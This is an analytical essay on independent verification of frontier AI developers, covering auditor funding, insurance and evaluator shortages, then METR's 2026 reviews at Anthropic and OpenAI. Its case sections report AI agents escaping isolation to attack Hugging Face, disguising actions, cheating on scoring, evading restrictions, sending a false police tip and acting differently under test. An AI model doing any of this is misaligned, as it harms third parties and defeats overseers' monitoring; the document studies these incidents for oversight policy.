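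### Assignment, pooled money and second checks

The most direct remedy is for the state to choose the verifier. California's November report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. Random assignment was part of the reform that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, though the experiment combined it with central payment and rechecks. Purely random assignment would suit AI poorly because verifiers have different specialities, as Apollo and Transluce do. The state could instead choose at random among the verifiers competent to do a particular job, if there were at least two.

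Pooled funding keeps a verifier's income from depending on any one client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. A nonprofit would run the fund and choose, pay and rotate the assessors. Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

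If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked an assessor's findings could threaten to leave the fund. A compulsory levy would prevent that. But assessors would also need a legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, because a company could still refuse to let them in. California's report suggests another levy, a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to finance public computing, but this could give developers a reason to buy cheaper audits.

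A second assessment can reveal that the first was too lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings. But the provision doesn't require a different IVO to do it, and an IVO repeating its own work would have a strong incentive to confirm it. The government would need to appoint a different IVO, and preferably choose some cases at random so that verifiers couldn't predict which ones would be reassessed.

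Doing other business with a developer can give auditors another reason to be lenient, so some rules ban it. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. AB 1405 forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work, which might prevent an organisation from auditing a model it had helped debug. Strict bans also reduce the already small number of experts available for audits.

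Brundage and colleagues want a public-interest body to audit the verifiers, modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. It could detect leniency that no single developer or verifier would report. It would help most if verifiers shared enough detail for others to repeat their work.

Compulsory audits also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. This is a reason to let verifiers choose some of their own tests, since a developer can't work out the minimum needed to pass tests it doesn't know about. It is a weaker reason to keep audits voluntary, because the developers who most need one could then refuse it.

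### Would an insurer check more carefully?

AI Frontiers proposes making liability insurance compulsory. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that overlooked dangers would pay for the resulting accidents. The Institute for Law & AI points out that insurers can win customers by reducing risk and lowering premiums, and that once they have sold a policy, they gain directly from any further reduction in risk. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

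An insurer's incentive to require safety work depends heavily on how much damage its policy covers. The developer in the earlier examples can spend $50 million a year to cut its yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 3% to 1%. If the policy covers all the damage, that work cuts the insurer's expected claims from $300 million a year to $100 million. The insurer could insist on the work and still offer a premium low enough to leave the developer better off. If the policy covers only $1 billion, expected claims fall by just $20 million a year, so the insurer has no reason to demand $50 million of work. The policy would need to cover at least $2.5 billion for the reduction in expected claims to match the cost of the work.

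Rare accidents also make it easy for an insurer to be careless. An insurer that charged this developer as though its risk were 1% would probably still go five years without a claim. Its managers could win business with low premiums and collect bonuses long before anyone noticed the mistake. Regulators would have to make the insurer hold enough capital, so they would need some independent estimate of the risk.

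Insurers also can't easily see what they are insuring. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they can't tell which models their customers run or whether the safety controls customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and the industry still never built a way to verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it. CSIS is mainly concerned with companies that use AI, but an insurer of a frontier developer would face the same problem with much larger sums at stake. That insurer would probably need to hire the same evaluators that IVOs do.

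Trout (2024) proposes that the government itself insure against harms too large for any private insurer to cover. Developers above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay fees based on their risk, so safer ones would pay less. Somebody would still have to measure that risk, and the government would face pressure to keep fees low for an industry it wanted to promote. Trout acknowledges that even a government couldn't pay for a disaster that threatened humanity's existence.

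AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and earn regular payments from the developer, but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Because the money is already set aside, victims don't depend on an insurer's ability to pay. But the bond can't pay more than investors put in, and it might pay nothing if a disaster falls outside the written definition.

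Compulsory insurance is therefore most promising for accidents large enough to worry an insurer but small enough for it to cover. For larger accidents, a fee that reflected the developer's real risk could still encourage caution, but regulators would need other ways to prevent the harm.

### Too few people to do the checking

Most of these remedies assume that the government has several good verifiers to choose from. CNBC describes today's evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, with no settled source of income. Apollo's commitment to OpenAI was six people for four months, or two person-years of work. If five developers each hosted four teams of that size all year, evaluators would need 120 people on site, slightly more than the number of resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those people would need skills that AI developers are also hiring for.

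The work also uses a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. So METR depended on the company it was investigating for an essential resource. A $10 million contribution to Koivula and Tlaie's fund would cover the computing for 25 such investigations, but no staff.

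The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for the shortage. Very large developers wouldn't have to retain an IVO until a year after the government had licensed the first one with room for a client. But a single small IVO could start that year for all of them. Officials might then license weaker applicants to meet demand, or hesitate to revoke a bad verifier's licence because its clients couldn't find another. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

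Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, argues that a yearly report would come too late and that Congress should build capacity before the duty begins. It suggests publishing verifiers' waiting times and letting developers carry valid test results over to a new verifier. This would make it easier to leave a slow or incompetent verifier, but also a strict one unless the new verifier received the old one's criticisms too. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits aren't enough, so he wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. That would avoid the conflict over fees, but the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

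## What outside checks of AI developers have found

In 2026 the nonprofit METR spent weeks inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Few outsiders have seen as much of a frontier developer's work, so its findings give a good idea of how much outsiders can learn about safety effort when the developer cooperates.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work. If Anthropic built each new model in half the time, the same safety staff would have half as long to study it before the next one arrived.

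Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people, who did roughly half a person-year of work. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mainly to analyse the data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team also saw scores for unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

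METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. After weighing all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the causes add together, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

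Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can examine the trend in test scores but have to trust METR about the rest.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Assessors can also leak secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, although it believes they got no sensitive information. These are reasons to keep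 the evidence from competitors, but a regulator could still read the full report in private.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This is the most relevant measurement for judging safety effort, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, and METR reached no conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but an assessor with a legal right to the data could have continued.

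METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

### What readers of Anthropic's August report couldn't tell

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

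METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public statement may still have been literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. California's law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses reasonable ones made in good faith, so it is unclear whether the law would cover a case like this. METR noticed the problem because it could compare the public wording with the private numbers.

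METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A small understatement matters more when a company is close to a threshold that is supposed to make it more careful.

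METR had found larger problems in Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. In informal polls in October, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

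Reviews can also change what a developer publishes. In March, METR (2026) examined two versions of an Anthropic report on whether a model might commit sabotage and expected the company to update the public version to match the later one.

People without access had to estimate the speed-up from what Anthropic published. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was helping as much as if everyone at the company worked four times as fast. These estimates concern individual output, which is only loosely related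 to the pace of progress because researchers still have to wait for experiments.

Released models were also a poor guide to the pace of progress, because much of the evidence for a sustained acceleration came from models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump with Claude Mythos.

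Anthropic had a similar difficulty explaining the Mythos jump. It attributed the gains to human researchers, based on interviews with the people involved. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company admitting that these interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data, for a total of six days. The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the computing credits.

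OpenAI decided what Wijk and colleagues could investigate. They looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They had a narrower question than the team at Anthropic and could publish more of the evidence for their answer.

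An outside check found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another during a test, had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face could see only the part that reached its own systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking another company. A law that requires developers to report incidents quickly does little good if they haven't noticed the incidents.

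The volume of evidence was also a problem. The agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, so three people reading full time for six days would each have had to read about 3,900 a day. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI tools to do the reading, and describe those tools as often unreliable.

In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. An inspector at an AI developer has to consider whether the model has falsified its logs, as well as whether the company has. METR argued in October that developers should therefore protect the tools that record their models' behaviour as carefully as other critical security systems.

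Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge worrying that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell how much milder the wording became. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to soften a report.

A more thorough investigation would need much more access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks the necessary steps include running all the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators might even retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. The six-day investigation could establish a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about what in their training led them to do it.

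In a separate three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges' return visits revealed how unreliable the first readings had been.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

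Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigation. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The two sides disagree about the reason.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the company told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company objected to how much he talked to outside safety organisations, and denies leaking its intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* describes a joint letter in which the three say Balesni took care to remove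 sensitive details before sharing material.

In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI says that a thorough investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It didn't say what else the three researchers had done, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private. In an earlier statement, which thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes from the Wall Street Journal, the company accused them of mishandling information "outside established company procedures".

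Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. Even if OpenAI is right, a remaining employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations with an assessor are safe, and may decide to say less. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. One dispute is poor evidence of how many other employees now keep quiet. A confidential survey, like the one Boeing gave its representatives, would be better evidence.

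The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveys developers about their whistleblowing policies, but such a policy might not have helped in this case. OpenAI presents the case as one about confidential information, which a whistleblowing policy may not cover. A regulator could instead give assessors a legal right to specified kinds of information and forbid developers from punishing staff who supply it. The lieutenants who kept the Royal Navy's logs had similar protection.

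### What the developers reported themselves

Some of the most serious findings came from the developers themselves. In October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

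In July, a model sent a false tip to a police website. The police treated it as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable. The police had the tip, but only Anthropic's records could show where it came from. Bot Mutiny mentions another case, in which Claude got around a paywall to collect public vote counts for an internal project, although nobody had asked it to.

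Anthropic also found a failure in its own safeguards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in an automatic filter, which Anthropic didn't notice while it lasted. The gap led the company to revise its earlier assessment of some chemical and biological risks. The argument for delegated autonomy depends on a developer knowing much more about its safety work than a regulator could. Developers probably still do, but in these cases the developer's own knowledge was months out of date.

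In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Anthropic revealed much that it didn't have to, including mistakes that thezvi would have expected it to make but not to admit. A regulator that penalised Anthropic for the eleven-month gap would discourage its competitors from looking for gaps of their own.

OpenAI published its account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and says that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has also introduced safety cases, written arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

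Outsiders could verify some of these measures much more easily than others. An assessor could test the halting system by ordering a stop at a random moment and timing it. A safety case is harder to judge because, as with a meat plant's hazard plan, the assessor has to notice dangers that the company left out. The pause is stronger evidence of effort than a promise, since OpenAI lost almost two weeks of work on its best models. But it followed a failure, so it is weak evidence of how willing the company is to delay when nothing has gone wrong.

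### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers without inside access can still compare developers' promises with their visible actions. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed scoring guide for these commitments and applies it to the public record of 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only a little over 50%.

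The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where their average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 got zero. The study measures how well companies can demonstrate that they kept their commitments, and they are least willing to describe their security. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, so the zeros don't mean that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. A company that described mediocre security in detail might do fairly well.

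Such scores can also reward a company for promising less. A developer that keeps eight of its ten promises scores 80%. If it then withdraws the two it broke, it scores 100% without doing any more safety work. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index partly avoids this because its reviewers also noted when companies had weakened earlier pledges.

METR's review of the August report shows that outside reviewers can need inside access to check a published commitment. METR needed figures that Anthropic hadn't published to assess whether the company had crossed its own threshold. Even with those figures, METR could say only that it plausibly had.

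### Why good test results may not carry over

Much of the outside checking of AI developers is testing, and a test is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way in real use. Suppose a model takes forbidden actions in 5% of real tasks. If it recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, the testers will see forbidden actions only 1% of the time. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

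The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly expected the scoring system to check the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so many of them looked for ways to make their work appear legitimate. A safety test that relies on a model's own record of its work could fail if the model makes that record look legitimate in the same way.

METR tried to detect this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, using AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this review helped to establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only while that reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing, and Korbak warned that OpenAI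 was losing the ability to monitor reasoning in this way. The checklist depends on the developer's honesty.

Anthropic's best tests of automated research have also become too easy for its newest models, so a high score no longer distinguishes a capable model from a much more capable one. The index behind METR's estimate has a related weakness, because it covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to define. Results can also become outdated as new models are released. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic argued its assessment of sabotage risk from two Claude models would also apply to certain future ones. This saves effort, but someone has to decide whether each new model is similar enough for the assessment to apply.

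Making tests safer can make them less realistic. In response to their incidents, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, and OpenAI did the same for its frontier training. This protects outsiders from accidents. But customers will give the finished models internet access, and a model that behaved well in a closed environment may behave differently online.

### What outsiders could see, and on what terms

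| How outsiders learned of it | What they learned |
|---|---|
| Unaided | That someone had broken into Hugging Face; that a false tip had reached the police; how fast released models were improving; which promises companies had published |
| With the developer's permission | How fast unreleased models were improving; how the private and public August reports differed; what the agents wrote to one another; weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring |
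| Because the developer told them | Whose agents had broken into Hugging Face; where the false tip came from; the eleven-month gap in a filter; why OpenAI paused its training |
| Not yet | How Anthropic divides its computing power; what evidence OpenAI had against the three researchers; whether OpenAI's fixes work |

On their own, outsiders mostly saw the effects of failures and the companies' own claims. They learned almost nothing about the effort developers put into safety unless a developer gave them access or disclosed it, and a developer can refuse to do either where the law doesn't require it. The European Commission's power to demand access could change this, but so far it has inquired into the incidents only through written questions.

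These episodes are also an unusual sample. METR says it has run pilot risk assessments with only five companies. Nearly all the detailed findings concern OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies that never invite outside reviewers produce no findings. Conditions at other companies are probably worse if developers mostly agree to checks when they expect to do well, but may be better if developers mostly agree after an embarrassing incident, as OpenAI did. METR also took part in most of these checks, so anything its methods tend to miss could be missing from all of them.

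These episodes show that a developer can fail to notice for months that a safeguard isn't working, and that a public summary can mislead readers without being false. They don't show how often either happens. METR staff have attacked the internal monitoring at two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new weaknesses both times. Two cases are weak evidence of how common such weaknesses are. Even if only 22% of all developers had weaknesses that such an attack would find, the chance of finding them at both of two randomly chosen developers would be about 5%, and Anthropic and OpenAI weren't a random sample.
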